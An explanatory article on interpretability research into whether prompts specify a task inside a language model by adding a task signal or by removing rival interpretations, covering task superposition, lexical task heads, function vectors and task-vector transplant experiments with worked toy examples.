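# How Prompts Specify a Task Inside Language Models: Adding a Signal or Removing Rival Interpretations

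## What does it mean to specify a task inside a language model?

A prompt, the text a user gives a language model, specifies a task when it leads the model to do that task and not another. A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It has no separate setting for "translate" or "classify", so the prompt has to determine the task. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have proposed two accounts of how this works. In one, the prompt causes the model to add a signal for the intended task to its internal state. In the other, the internal state begins with material for many tasks, and the prompt causes the model to remove the material for the wrong ones.

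The prompt "Marie Curie, label:" fits several tasks. The continuation is "physicist" if the label is a profession, "female" if it is a gender, and "Poland" or "France" if it is a country, depending on whether birth or later citizenship counts. A rival task is one that fits the prompt but isn't the one the user intended. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, tried a prompt of the same form, "Donald Trump, label:", and got "President" where the intended label was "Male". Their models scored close to zero on bare prompts like this, though a wrong answer was often a plausible answer to some other task.

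A user can narrow the choice by instruction or by example. An instruction describes the task in words, such as "Give this person's profession." Examples show the task, as in "Frida Kahlo, label: painter. Alan Turing, label: mathematician. Marie Curie, label:". A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot, and one with a few is called few-shot. In-context learning is doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

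The instruction names the task but leaves the form of the answer open, so "physicist", "Physics" and "She was a physicist and chemist" all comply. The examples show the form and rule out any task that would not have produced their labels. The label "painter", for instance, rules out naming the person's country or gender. But the examples don't name the task, and those two pairs don't show whether the label means the job a person trained for or the one that made them famous. The choice of prompt also has large practical effects. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for the antonyms of a fixed set of words. Its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four with the wording of the instruction or the number of examples.

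An expression is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning, whereas underspecification also depends on context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines an instruction as underspecified when it and its context together do not determine which action the user wants. "Marie Curie, label:" is no longer underspecified in a spreadsheet column headed "Profession". Context can also make a clear instruction underspecified. A programmer understands "Delete the old branch" (a branch is a parallel version of a project's code), but in a project with three old branches, the instruction does not determine which one to delete. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the operation, the object and the scope as the parts that an instruction can leave unstated.

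A misread prompt is harder to correct when the system acts on it, because the system may have deleted a branch before anyone sees the mistake, whereas a user who gets a wrong label can ask again. Ji and colleagues tested coding agents, which run commands on a user's behalf, and found that the agents mostly guessed when a request was underspecified.

### From a prompt to a next word

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state it receives. It reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update on:

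new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it, but the stream itself does no processing.

The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. The attention part consists of attention heads, each of which copies information from some token positions to others. Task specification depends on this copying because the model predicts the next word from the hidden state of the last token, which in the Curie prompt is the colon. The colon's starting vector contains nothing about physics or Poland, so attention heads have to bring in that information from "Marie Curie". They also have to bring in whatever an instruction or a set of examples contributes. Experimenters therefore tend to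 measure and edit the hidden state at the last token.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix, the unembedding, and gets one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_N)]

Here z_i is the logit of token i and N is the vocabulary size. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole last step as softmax(W·LN(h)), where h is the final hidden state, W is the unembedding, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a roughly standard size.

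### Concepts as directions

Nothing so far links a hidden state to a concept such as "country". The usual link is the linear representation hypothesis, on which a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. A hidden state is then a sum: so much of one direction, so much of another. For the colon in the Curie prompt, suppose that

h = 2·(profession) + 2·(country) + 2·(gender) + everything else

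where each name stands for a direction of length 1, at right angles to the others. Leaving out "everything else", this is the state (2, 2, 2).

A subspace is a set of directions, usually far fewer than the whole space has. A projection keeps the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace and discards the rest. Projecting (2, 2, 2) onto the profession direction gives (2, 0, 0). Projecting out the country direction instead gives (2, 0, 2). The formula for projecting out a direction d from a state h is h − (d·h)d, where the inner product d·h measures how much of d the state contains. Real residual streams have from hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues note that a single head often works in only 64 or 128 of them, so there is room for many subspaces. This example uses directions at right angles for simplicity. When two directions overlap, projecting one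 out also removes part of the other.

The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about every concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some arrange numbers along a spiral. Researchers have found a linear map from countries to their capitals but none from companies to their chief executives, even in models that correctly answer questions about both. The weaker claim that some concepts lie along directions has plenty of support, but it is hard to refute because anyone can dismiss a counterexample as a concept the claim doesn't cover.

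Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset. In one of their cases, researchers trained a small transformer on the board game Othello, then tried to recover the board from its hidden states using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take hidden states as input. Probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99%. The hidden states did encode the board, but by whose pieces they were rather than by color. Similarly, when a researcher looking for rival tasks fails to find the country direction, the model may have discarded the country or the researcher may have looked for the wrong thing.

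A successful search shows that someone can read the concept out of the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes to match.

### The two hypotheses

Start from (2, 2, 2), and suppose the user adds an instruction or some examples that pick out the profession.

- **Addition.** The prompt causes the model to write a component for the intended task into the hidden state, and leaves the components of the rival tasks in place. The state becomes, say, (5, 2, 2).
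- **Removal.** The prompt causes the model to shrink or delete the components of the rival tasks, and leaves the component of the intended task in place. The state becomes (2, 0.5, 0.5), or (2, 0, 0) if the deletion is complete.

Cho and colleagues argue for removal, at least for few-shot prompts. They think a zero-shot hidden state already contains information for all the possible tasks, and the examples filter it. The case for addition relies on task vectors, which are activation vectors that researchers compute from prompts and insert into another run to make the model do a task. Both hypotheses could be true, since one attention head could write "profession" while another cancels "country".

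Layers can only add to the residual stream, so a model has to remove information by adding something that cancels it. According to Elhage and colleagues, information persists in a subspace unless a later layer deletes it by reading it and writing out its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which one component writes to the residual stream, later components read and use what it wrote, and then another component reads the same material and writes a negative copy.

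An update counts as removal when it depends on what is already there, not merely because it has a minus sign. To delete a country component of 2, the model must write −2, and to delete one of 5, it must write −5. Adding a fixed vector with −2 along the country direction would delete the first but leave 3 of the second. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make a similar distinction between the tools researchers use. The effect of adding a vector depends on its length, while the effect of projecting it out depends only on its direction.

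### Why the output cannot decide between them

Suppose that the three readings of the Curie prompt have logits (2, 2, 2), so that each has a probability of one third. Adding 3 to the profession logit gives (5, 2, 2), and the probability of "physicist" becomes

exp(5) / [exp(5) + 2·exp(2)] = 148.4 / 163.2 ≈ 0.91

Subtracting 3 from each of the other two gives (2, −1, −1), and the probability becomes

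exp(2) / [exp(2) + 2·exp(−1)] = 7.39 / 8.12 ≈ 0.91

The two sets of logits give exactly the same probabilities. Each logit in the second set is 3 lower than in the first, and the resulting factor of exp(−3) cancels from the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax. Sampling more answers from the model, or even reading off its exact probabilities, would therefore not distinguish the two sets.

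A real vocabulary has many more than three tokens, but the extra tokens help us tell addition from subtraction only if we already know that the subtraction leaves their logits unchanged. Suppose an unrelated word has a logit of 0 in both cases. The probability of "physicist" is then 0.90 after the addition and 0.81 after the subtraction. But neither hypothesis covers unrelated words, so the subtraction could also lower this word's logit by 3, which would make the two probabilities equal again.

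A theory can predict a model's outputs very well without showing whether the prompt adds a signal or removes rival interpretations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's behaviour by the log-odds of a concept, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative. In this account, each example in the prompt adds evidence, which raises the log-odds. Across five datasets, the paper's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the language model's probabilities on held-out cases. But in the toy example, the log-odds of profession against country rise from 0 to 3 by either route, so distinguishing the routes requires evidence from inside the model, however closely the predictions fit its outputs.

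### Suppression and erasure

"Removing" a rival task inside the model can mean suppressing it or erasing it. Suppression is any fall in the task's influence on the output, whether or not information about the task remains in the model. Erasure changes the representation so that a stated class of predictors can no longer recover the concept. Both routes in the softmax example, including the one that only added something, suppress the country reading by lowering its probability from 0.33 to 0.05.

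Layer normalisation makes it easier to confuse adding a signal with removing its rivals. If (2, 2, 2) were the whole hidden state and addition turned it into (5, 2, 2), rescaling to the original length would cut each rival component from 2 to about 1.2. A researcher who then measured the components would see the rivals shrink by 40%, although no part of the model had specifically suppressed them. The rivals would keep their proportions to one another, and no information about them would be lost.

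Erasure is testable because it is defined for a stated class of predictors. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for erasing concepts, uses a condition called guardedness, under which no predictor in the class does better than one that always gives the same answer. For linear predictors, this holds exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept. If hidden states for French people and for Polish people have the same average, no linear probe can separate them, though a nonlinear one still might.

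*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that a network can retain information about a feature after its output stops showing it. The paper uses a network small enough to trace completely, which compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them. The researchers trained 100 such networks to stop outputting one feature, B, and then measured how well B's output separated inputs with B from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.505. When they restored one number, the bias on B's output, to its earlier value, the score rose to 0.815, because the signal had been below the threshold at which the output switches on. The result doesn't show that networks tend to preserve what they suppress, since the researchers had frozen the compressing half of the network and B's information could not have left it.

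When they let that half train as well, a linear probe's score on the compressed state fell from 0.867 to 0.511, and restoring the bias no longer helped. B was nearly undetectable with a linear probe, but more flexible predictors could still detect some information about it in networks whose representation of B had weakened.

Restoration works as a test on larger networks too. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applies it to image classifiers that have supposedly unlearned a class of pictures. It turns the internal features for that class back up, and if the classifier recognises the class again, the unlearning had only suppressed it. The same reasoning applies to prompts. If a few-shot prompt removes the country reading of "Marie Curie, label:", some predictors must be able to find the country in the hidden state before the examples are added but not afterwards. Whether they can find it beforehand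 also has to be tested, since the model might never have represented all three readings at once.

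## Do rival readings of a prompt exist side by side in the model?

The removal hypothesis holds only if the hidden state carries answers or task signals for several tasks before the prompt has determined which one applies. An attention head might copy "Poland" to the last token simply because it is a fact about Curie, even if nothing in the model corresponds to the task of naming a country. Or some component might write a signal for "name the country" before any head retrieves a country. Most experiments measure only candidate answers or only task signals, and evidence for candidate answers isn't evidence for task signals.

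### Prompts that mix several tasks

An early demonstration used models that are now old. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that mixed examples of several tasks. One prompt contained sums with the answers in digits, in English, in French and in Spanish, with 20 examples of each in random order, and ended with "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B gave a probability of 0.52 to the answer in digits, and 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22 to the three answers in words. Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition. (Interpretability researchers also use "superposition" for something else, a network's habit of packing many features into few neurons.)

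A model that matched its probabilities to the examples would have given each answer 0.25. Instead, the models favoured some answers in ways the examples did not explain. Llama-3 leaned towards digits and Qwen-1.5 towards English words. GPT-3.5 did not strongly favour any answer to the sums, but when the prompt mixed three tasks on a country's name (give the capital, give the continent, put the name in capitals), it strongly favoured the capital city. In all four mixtures that Xiong and colleagues tried, every model gave a non-negligible median probability to at least two of the three or four tasks, which is a modest bar. In a mixture that asked for the first or last letter of a word, in upper or lower case, all the models gave almost no probability to either last-letter task.

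The paper describes the models as doing several tasks in a single inference call, which overstates the result for long answers. The researchers scored "cent soixante-quatorze" by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the earlier ones. So at the arrow, the model's hidden state only has to support "cent" as the first word. For that, it needs to represent French as an option and the sum as more than a hundred, and the model can work out the rest after "cent". The letter tasks are clearer evidence because each answer is one character, and the models did split their probability between upper and lower case.

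Xiong and colleagues also report that after the first token, a model tends to continue with a single task, a limitation they call "generation collapse". This is to be expected, because once the model has written "cent", only the French answer fits. The collapse is therefore not evidence that the tasks were competing inside the model.

To test whether the models had simply learned to imitate mixed lists, which are common enough on the web, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on prompts that each contained only one task, such as returning the second character of an eight-character string. When they tested it on prompts where half the examples returned the second character and half the sixth, it gave each answer a probability of about 0.5, although its training data contained no mixed prompts.

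Inside Llama-3 8B, they extracted task vectors from mixed prompts and found them roughly between the vectors for the individual tasks, at a position that depended on the mix. When they inserted weighted averages of two task vectors into runs with no examples, the model gave probability to both tasks' answers. However, it put more probability on irrelevant outputs than it did with real mixed prompts, and the split between the tasks followed the weights less closely. They concluded that averaging is enough to produce the effect but does not fully explain it.

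In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the examples in a prompt combine. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and with function vectors, which are task vectors built from the outputs of selected attention heads. For each example, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples and recorded the vector the heads produced. A weighted sum of these single-example vectors closely matched the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). So where the task signal forms, the heads seem to add up the examples' contributions, with no obvious sign of selecting one over the rest. The paper leaves open whether tasks compete in later layers.

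The weights in that sum are not fixed, however. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which one example in three fitted only the intended task and the others also fitted a rival, as "cut: cut" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". In one test, three of the ten examples fitted only the intended task. When the researchers blocked attention between examples, these three received 32% of the heads' attention to examples, about their share of the prompt. Without the block, they received 61%. The ambiguous examples' share therefore fell from 68% to 39%, and the rival reading weakened because the heads copied less of it to the last token, without any component having to delete it there.

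A model can also represent a task without using it. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) distinguishes information about which task a prompt contains from representations that can make a model do the task in a fresh run. The latter became active only sporadically during a prompt, even though they drew on evidence from many examples.

The larger problem for the removal hypothesis is that mixed prompts supply the rival readings. The French reading of "91 + 83 →" was available because the researchers had put 20 French examples before it. Superposition shows that a hidden state can represent several tasks at once, but Cho and colleagues' account requires the tasks to be represented before the model sees any examples.

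### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues found task signals that people can read. They were searching attention heads for the reason accuracy varies so much with a prompt's wording. They tested 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 simple tasks, including antonyms, plurals, translation, capitals and the makers of products. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads.

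Yang and colleagues use the logit lens, which here means multiplying the output of one head by the unembedding as if it were the final hidden state, then reading off the tokens with the highest scores. On the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", one head in layer 16 gave "cities", "towns" and the Chinese word for city. On antonym prompts, other heads gave "opposite" and "reverse". Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads because the words they produce describe the task rather than answer it. The layer-16 head isn't specific to cities, since it gave "companies" when the task was to name the maker of a product.

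The definition is loose. A head qualifies for a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words that describe the task, and it qualifies for a style of prompt if it qualifies for at least 10% of the prompts in that style. The researchers wrote the lists themselves, but later had three other language models write lists too and found comparable heads. The method also misses any task signal that doesn't translate into words.

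With that definition, 73% of a task's lexical task heads on average were the same for instructions as for examples. The count covers only prompts that the model answered correctly. Overlap alone would not show that the heads do the same job in both cases, so the researchers also moved their outputs from one run to another:

1. They ran many prompts for a task, such as finding capitals, and averaged each lexical task head's output over them. The average keeps what the prompts have in common and blurs out the particular answers.
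2. They ran a bare prompt, "Japan:", on which the model had failed to give the capital.
3. In that run they replaced the heads' outputs with the averages, scaled up by some factor, and checked whether the model now answered "Tokyo".

Averages from instructions and averages from examples worked about equally well. Averages from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not produce capitals, even though related tasks use many of the same heads. Depending on the task, the heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance. At the low end, most of the performance must come from something else. One candidate is the function vector, whose heads were largely different from the lexical ones. A model seems to have more than one kind of task signal, so a researcher who switches off one kind may leave another in place.

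Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts it got wrong. Adding examples also increased the heads' activity, and in 14 of the 17 tasks this activity rose with accuracy. To test whether weak activation caused the errors, Yang and colleagues took prompts that had failed and replaced the heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This repaired some of the failures but not all, and too much scaling does harm. When the researchers strengthened "Python" heads while a model was completing JavaScript code, a small factor changed nothing, a moderate one made the model write Python instead 90% of the time, and a large one reduced the output to repetitions of the word "Python".

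The paper also describes a second set of heads, retrieval heads, whose outputs decode to the answer, such as "Tokyo". Earlier research had found that such heads extract many attributes of a subject, so "Japan" can yield "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos". Yang and colleagues suggest that a signal like "cities" from the task heads acts as a filter on the retrieval heads, narrowing these attributes to the one the task calls for. This is close to the picture behind the removal hypothesis, since many candidate answers are present and a task signal selects among them.

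Their test supports only half of that account. When they strengthened the task heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each contributed a higher logit for it. A filter should also lower the logits of the wrong candidates, but the reported measurements cover only the right answer. A task signal that boosted "Tokyo" and left "kimonos" unchanged would have produced the same result.

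The paper has evidence of two task signals in one model on the same prompt, though they are not rivals. For the two-step task of naming the capital of the country where a park is located, the researchers found separate "country" heads and "capital city" heads. Activating them recovered between 12% and 50% of performance across three such tasks. The task requires both signals, so the result shows that signals can coexist, but not what happens when they conflict.

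### When an example fits two tasks

Yang and colleagues studied conflict between readings after noticing an error. The prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:" is meant to ask for producers, so the correct answer is Dodge, which made the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*. The model answered "America". The Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so "North Korea" can be its producer or its country, and the model apparently interpreted the task as naming countries.

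To test this, they ran many product names through two kinds of prompt, one with the misleading pair and one with an ordinary pair such as "Gmail: Google" in its place. Both kinds used the same number of examples and the same product names. With the misleading pair, fewer of the lexical task heads for "producer" were active and their outputs were weaker, while the heads for "country" were more active than with the ordinary pair. They say that the competing task dilutes the signal for the intended one.

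That is the paper's best evidence for rival task signals inside one run, but "dilutes" is too strong a word for what the comparison shows. Replacing "Gmail: Google" with "Hwasong-6: North Korea" both adds an example that fits the country task and removes one that clearly fits the producer task. The paper's results show that these heads become more active as examples accumulate, so losing a clear example could weaken the producer signal even if the country signal had no effect on it. Testing a third kind of prompt, with an uninformative pair in the same place, would help separate these explanations, as would turning down the country heads to see whether "Dodge" came back. The comparison records which heads were active but does not intervene on them, and the authors call this part of their work exploratory.

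The second test doesn't require the model to retrieve facts. It has to pick one number from each of several short lists. In the control prompts, [2, 5] gives 2 and [3, 4] gives 4, so the rule could be "pick the even number" but not "pick the first". In the ambiguous prompts, [2, 5] gives 2 and [4, 3] gives 4, which fits both rules. The researchers counted the even number as correct and used the same final lists in both conditions. Accuracy was 94% on the control prompts and 0% on the ambiguous ones.

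| Test | Intended task | Rival task | Effect of the ambiguous examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-6 | Name the producer | Name the country | Weaker "producer" heads, stronger "country" heads |
| Number lists | Pick the even number | Pick the first number | Accuracy falls from 94% to 0%, with a similar shift in the heads |

Both rules fit every example in the ambiguous prompts, so the 0% score reflects the model's consistent preference for the other rule over "even", rather than a failure to find the right one. The score also doesn't show that the "even" reading was absent. A model that always outputs its most probable answer scores 0% whether it gives the even number a probability of 0.49 or 0. Xiong and colleagues measured probabilities, which is why their results look like a blend of readings, while this score appears to show only one.

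Here, as in the Hwasong-6 test, fewer heads were active for the intended rule and more for the rival. But it is less clear what the "even" heads represent. Their top tokens were words like "pair", "two" and "duo", which describe a list of two numbers at least as well as evenness, whereas the top tokens for the other rule's heads were "first", "starting" and "beginning".

Both tests are also limited in the same way as the mixed prompts, because an example introduced the rival reading. "Hwasong-6: North Korea" brings in the country task much as 20 French sums bring in French. On a bare prompt like "Japan:", the repairs worked by strengthening a signal that was too weak or adding one that was missing. Yang and colleagues say such a signal has to overcome background noise, such as free association from "Bluesmobile" to the title of the film. Such noise is quite different from a hidden state that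 holds a full set of tasks until the wrong ones are removed. The lexical method can't rule out that such a set exists in a form that doesn't decode into words.

### One store of facts, or several?

So far, the candidate answers have come from a single store of facts about Curie or Japan, and the task determines which fact the model outputs. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) challenge the idea of a single store in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They use "task" to mean the format of a question, so asking for the capital of France in an open question and in a multiple-choice question counts as two tasks. "Format" is the clearer word here, because the requested fact is the same.

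Elhelo and colleagues first followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model, through its training, using published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. They tested 230 facts in six formats at 105 checkpoints. If all the formats draw on one store, a fact that the model can retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format it has already learned to handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that they could test. For a 32-billion-parameter version, the figure was 50.3%.

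The standard for handling a format was low, since the model only had to retrieve a quarter of the facts in it. A model at that level might miss a fact because it is still poor at multiple-choice questions, regardless of where the fact is stored. A statistical test partly addresses this worry. If performance depended only on how hard each fact and each format was, the sum of the two difficulties should predict how well the model does on each pair. The sum failed to predict this at every checkpoint, and in the final model 23% of the variation came from particular combinations of fact and format.

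The researchers then looked for the components involved, using four other models. For each pair of fact and format, they trained a mask that selects a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons. The training rewarded sets that met three conditions:

- **Necessity.** Switching the set off makes the model fail on that fact in that format.
- **Sufficiency.** If the researchers replace the subject's name with placeholder text, restoring the set's activity from a normal run brings the answer back.
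- **Specificity.** Neither intervention has much effect on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format.

They found such sets in all the models and for all the kinds of fact they tried. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a set cut accuracy on its own pair by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and changed accuracy elsewhere by at most 8%. Restoring a set's activity recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder.

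This weakens the case for one shared store, but less than it appears to from the numbers. The training penalised any component that mattered to more than one format, so the search would have passed over shared components. It shows that format-specific components exist, but not how much the formats share. There could also still be a shared store if one set of components holds the fact and others carry it to the output, with a different carrier for each format. Switching off a carrier would stop the answer in one format only, and restoring its activity would bring the answer back, so it would pass all three tests without storing anything. However, the sets were also specific to single facts. A separate carrier for every fact in every format is hard to distinguish from a separate copy of the fact, and the authors say they have not established how many sets of parameters encode each fact.

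The separation is also uneven. On a scale where 0 means that switching off a set affects only its target, formats in which the model chooses or verifies an answer averaged 0.21, and formats in which it produces one averaged 0.11. Facts that the model had learned to produce usually transferred to other formats, while facts it could only recognise often did not.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found extensive sharing between instructions and examples. The two results are compatible because the studies used different methods. Yang and colleagues counted overlaps among attention heads, using a generous definition of overlap, while the other study searched for differences among heads and neurons and penalised overlap. A model could use the same heads to signal "capital city" in every prompt but partly different components to retrieve "Paris" in each format.

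Separate storage would not refute the removal hypothesis, which concerns the hidden state during a run, not where the weights store a fact. The rival readings of the Curie prompt are also different facts, her profession and her country, which could be stored in different places under either account. Facts stored separately could still arrive together at the last token. Elhelo and colleagues found signs that a model draws on several encodings when it reasons in writing before it answers. For facts about landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, switching off the set for a *different* format lowered accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered directly, but by 11% to 31% when it reasoned first.

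Given separate storage, though, we can't assume that a model retrieves a fact in every relevant prompt just because the fact is in its weights. A model may be able to name Curie's country when asked, but if retrieval depends on the format of the question, it may never bring "Poland" into the hidden state when it reads "Marie Curie, label:". The examples that follow would then have no country to filter out.

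## What does adding a task vector show?

If the examples have no rival interpretations to remove, they must specify the task by adding a signal. The best-known evidence that they do comes from transplant experiments, in which researchers copy a task vector from a run with examples into a run without them. If the model then does the task, the vector was enough to specify it.

Two groups independently published this experiment in October 2023. One overwrote the hidden state with the vector, and the other added the vector to it. This difference affects what we can conclude from the results about whether prompts add a signal or remove rival interpretations.

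### Two ways to transplant a task

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". The last arrow does the job of the colon in the Curie prompt. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They put a dummy question after the examples, such as "Plum →" in place of "Corn →". Otherwise the vector could have contained the answer.
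2. They ran the model and copied the hidden state of the last arrow after a middle layer, L. This is the task vector.
3. They started a new run on "Corn →" alone.
4. At layer L of the new run, they replaced the arrow's hidden state with the task vector and let the remaining layers finish.

They chose layer L by testing different layers on a separate set of questions, and the best one was near the middle in every model. The tests covered 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, such as translating a word or giving the next letter, and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The transplant kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

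Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first tried something similar. They averaged the hidden state at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to a new run. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger signal, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task to the last token:

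1. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts for a task.
2. They ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, so that the examples no longer showed any consistent task.
3. In those runs, they replaced one head's output with its average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They repeated this for every head and kept the ones with the largest average effect across tasks. For GPT-J, they kept 10 heads out of 448.
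5. They summed the averages of these heads for one task. The sum is the function vector, v.
6. They added v to the hidden state of the last token in a new run, about a third of the way through the layers.

The last step is

new hidden state = h + αv

where h is the hidden state and α sets the strength of the intervention. Todd and colleagues added v as it was, so α was 1. Others search for the value of α that works best, and Wang and colleagues tried values up to 25 for Gemma-2-2B.

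| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without v | Accuracy with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | No examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled labels | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These averages over six tasks include only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples. They therefore show how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector restores, which is a more generous measure than accuracy on all questions. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) later extended the method from examples to written instructions.

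Hendel and colleagues took the term "task vector" from Ilharco and colleagues, who had used it for a direction in the space of a model's weights. Adding that kind of vector changes the model itself, so it affects every later prompt. The vectors in this section change only the hidden states of a single run.

### What overwriting hides

When Hendel and colleagues replaced the arrow's hidden state, they also discarded its contents. Suppose the state for a bare Curie prompt is (2, 2, 2), for profession, country and gender. The task vector would contain something like (5, 2, 2) if examples work by addition, or (2, 0, 0) if they work by removal. Replacing the old state with either vector will make the model favour the profession, so the transplant's success supports both hypotheses equally.

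*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes the transplant as adding the difference between the state with examples and the state without them. This description doesn't help distinguish the two hypotheses, because under the removal hypothesis the difference is (2, 0, 0) − (2, 2, 2) = (0, −2, −2), and adding this vector only removes the rival tasks.

Hendel and colleagues also tested conflicts between the prompt and the vector by giving the model examples of one task and overwriting the last arrow's state with the vector for another. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With examples that picked the last item of a list and a vector for the first item, it picked the first 78% of the time. This is good evidence that the later layers mostly use the state at the last token rather than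 the examples. It doesn't show that one task signal overrode another, because overwriting the arrow's state deleted the examples' signal there.

Todd and colleagues added their vector without removing the existing state, so it had to outweigh anything already there. In one test they used the text 'The word "x" can be understood as a synonym for', with various words in place of x. Adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions that contained the right antonym from 2.4% to 52.7%, even though the prompt still called for a synonym. This is the closest the two papers come to showing that an added signal can override a rival interpretation.

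But the function vector may suppress rival tasks as well as signaling the intended one. It is a sum of average head outputs, which could have negative components along the directions of rival tasks. The search for heads would not exclude such components. It selects heads that raise the probability of the right answer, and because of the softmax, a head can do that by lowering the logits of wrong answers.

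Averaging also makes the method poor at detecting removal in the strict sense, in which the update depends on what is already there. If a head writes −2 to delete a country component of 2, and −5 to delete one of 5, its average output is −3.5, which removes too much in the first case and too little in the second. The average could therefore make a head that filters well look mediocre, and the search might drop it, so the method will tend to find the parts of the mechanism that resemble fixed vectors.

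### What one vector can carry

Function vectors seem to redirect abilities a model already has. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested them on 12 tasks in six models. The vectors worked best on tasks the model already did relatively well without examples, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87 depending on the model. Some of this correlation would appear anyway, since easy tasks are easy by any method. But when the task was to name the category a word belongs to, accuracy with the vector was 0.902 for a Gemma base model and 0.085 for a Llama base model, which suggests that the outcome depends on the model's abilities as well as the task.

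In that study, the vector almost never harmed average performance on a task, though it may have made results worse on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists possible reasons why a fixed vector is unreliable. One is that different prompts may need different strengths, so the same α could be too weak for some and disrupt unrelated features in others. This would be expected if the vector were a substitute for an operation that adapts to each prompt, but other explanations on the list could also account for the unreliability.

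Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a more exact limit. Their conjecture is that an inserted task vector acts like one extra example, a blend of all the examples in the original prompt. They derive a prediction from a simplified transformer that has no softmax and no feed-forward layers. Such a model answers a question x by multiplying it by a matrix W that it estimates from the examples. With a single example, where the input a has the answer b, the estimate is proportional to

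W = b aᵀ

This matrix has rank one, which means that every answer it gives is a multiple of the same vector, b.

Suppose the task has to work in both directions, so that W turns x into y and y into x. Both x and y must then be multiples of b, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice to x gives c²x, which must equal x, so c is 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks a rank-one matrix can do are therefore copying its input and negating it.

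Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with prompts such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model has to switch the case of each letter. The model scored 1.00 with the full prompt but 0.55 with a task vector, typically giving the right letter in the wrong case about half the time. Task vectors did much better on the one-way versions, scoring 0.91 for capitalising and 0.99 for lowercasing. They also worked on two special cases that the algebra allows, scoring 0.98 on copying and 0.73 on antonyms, which are roughly negations. The full prompt scored 0.83 on antonyms.

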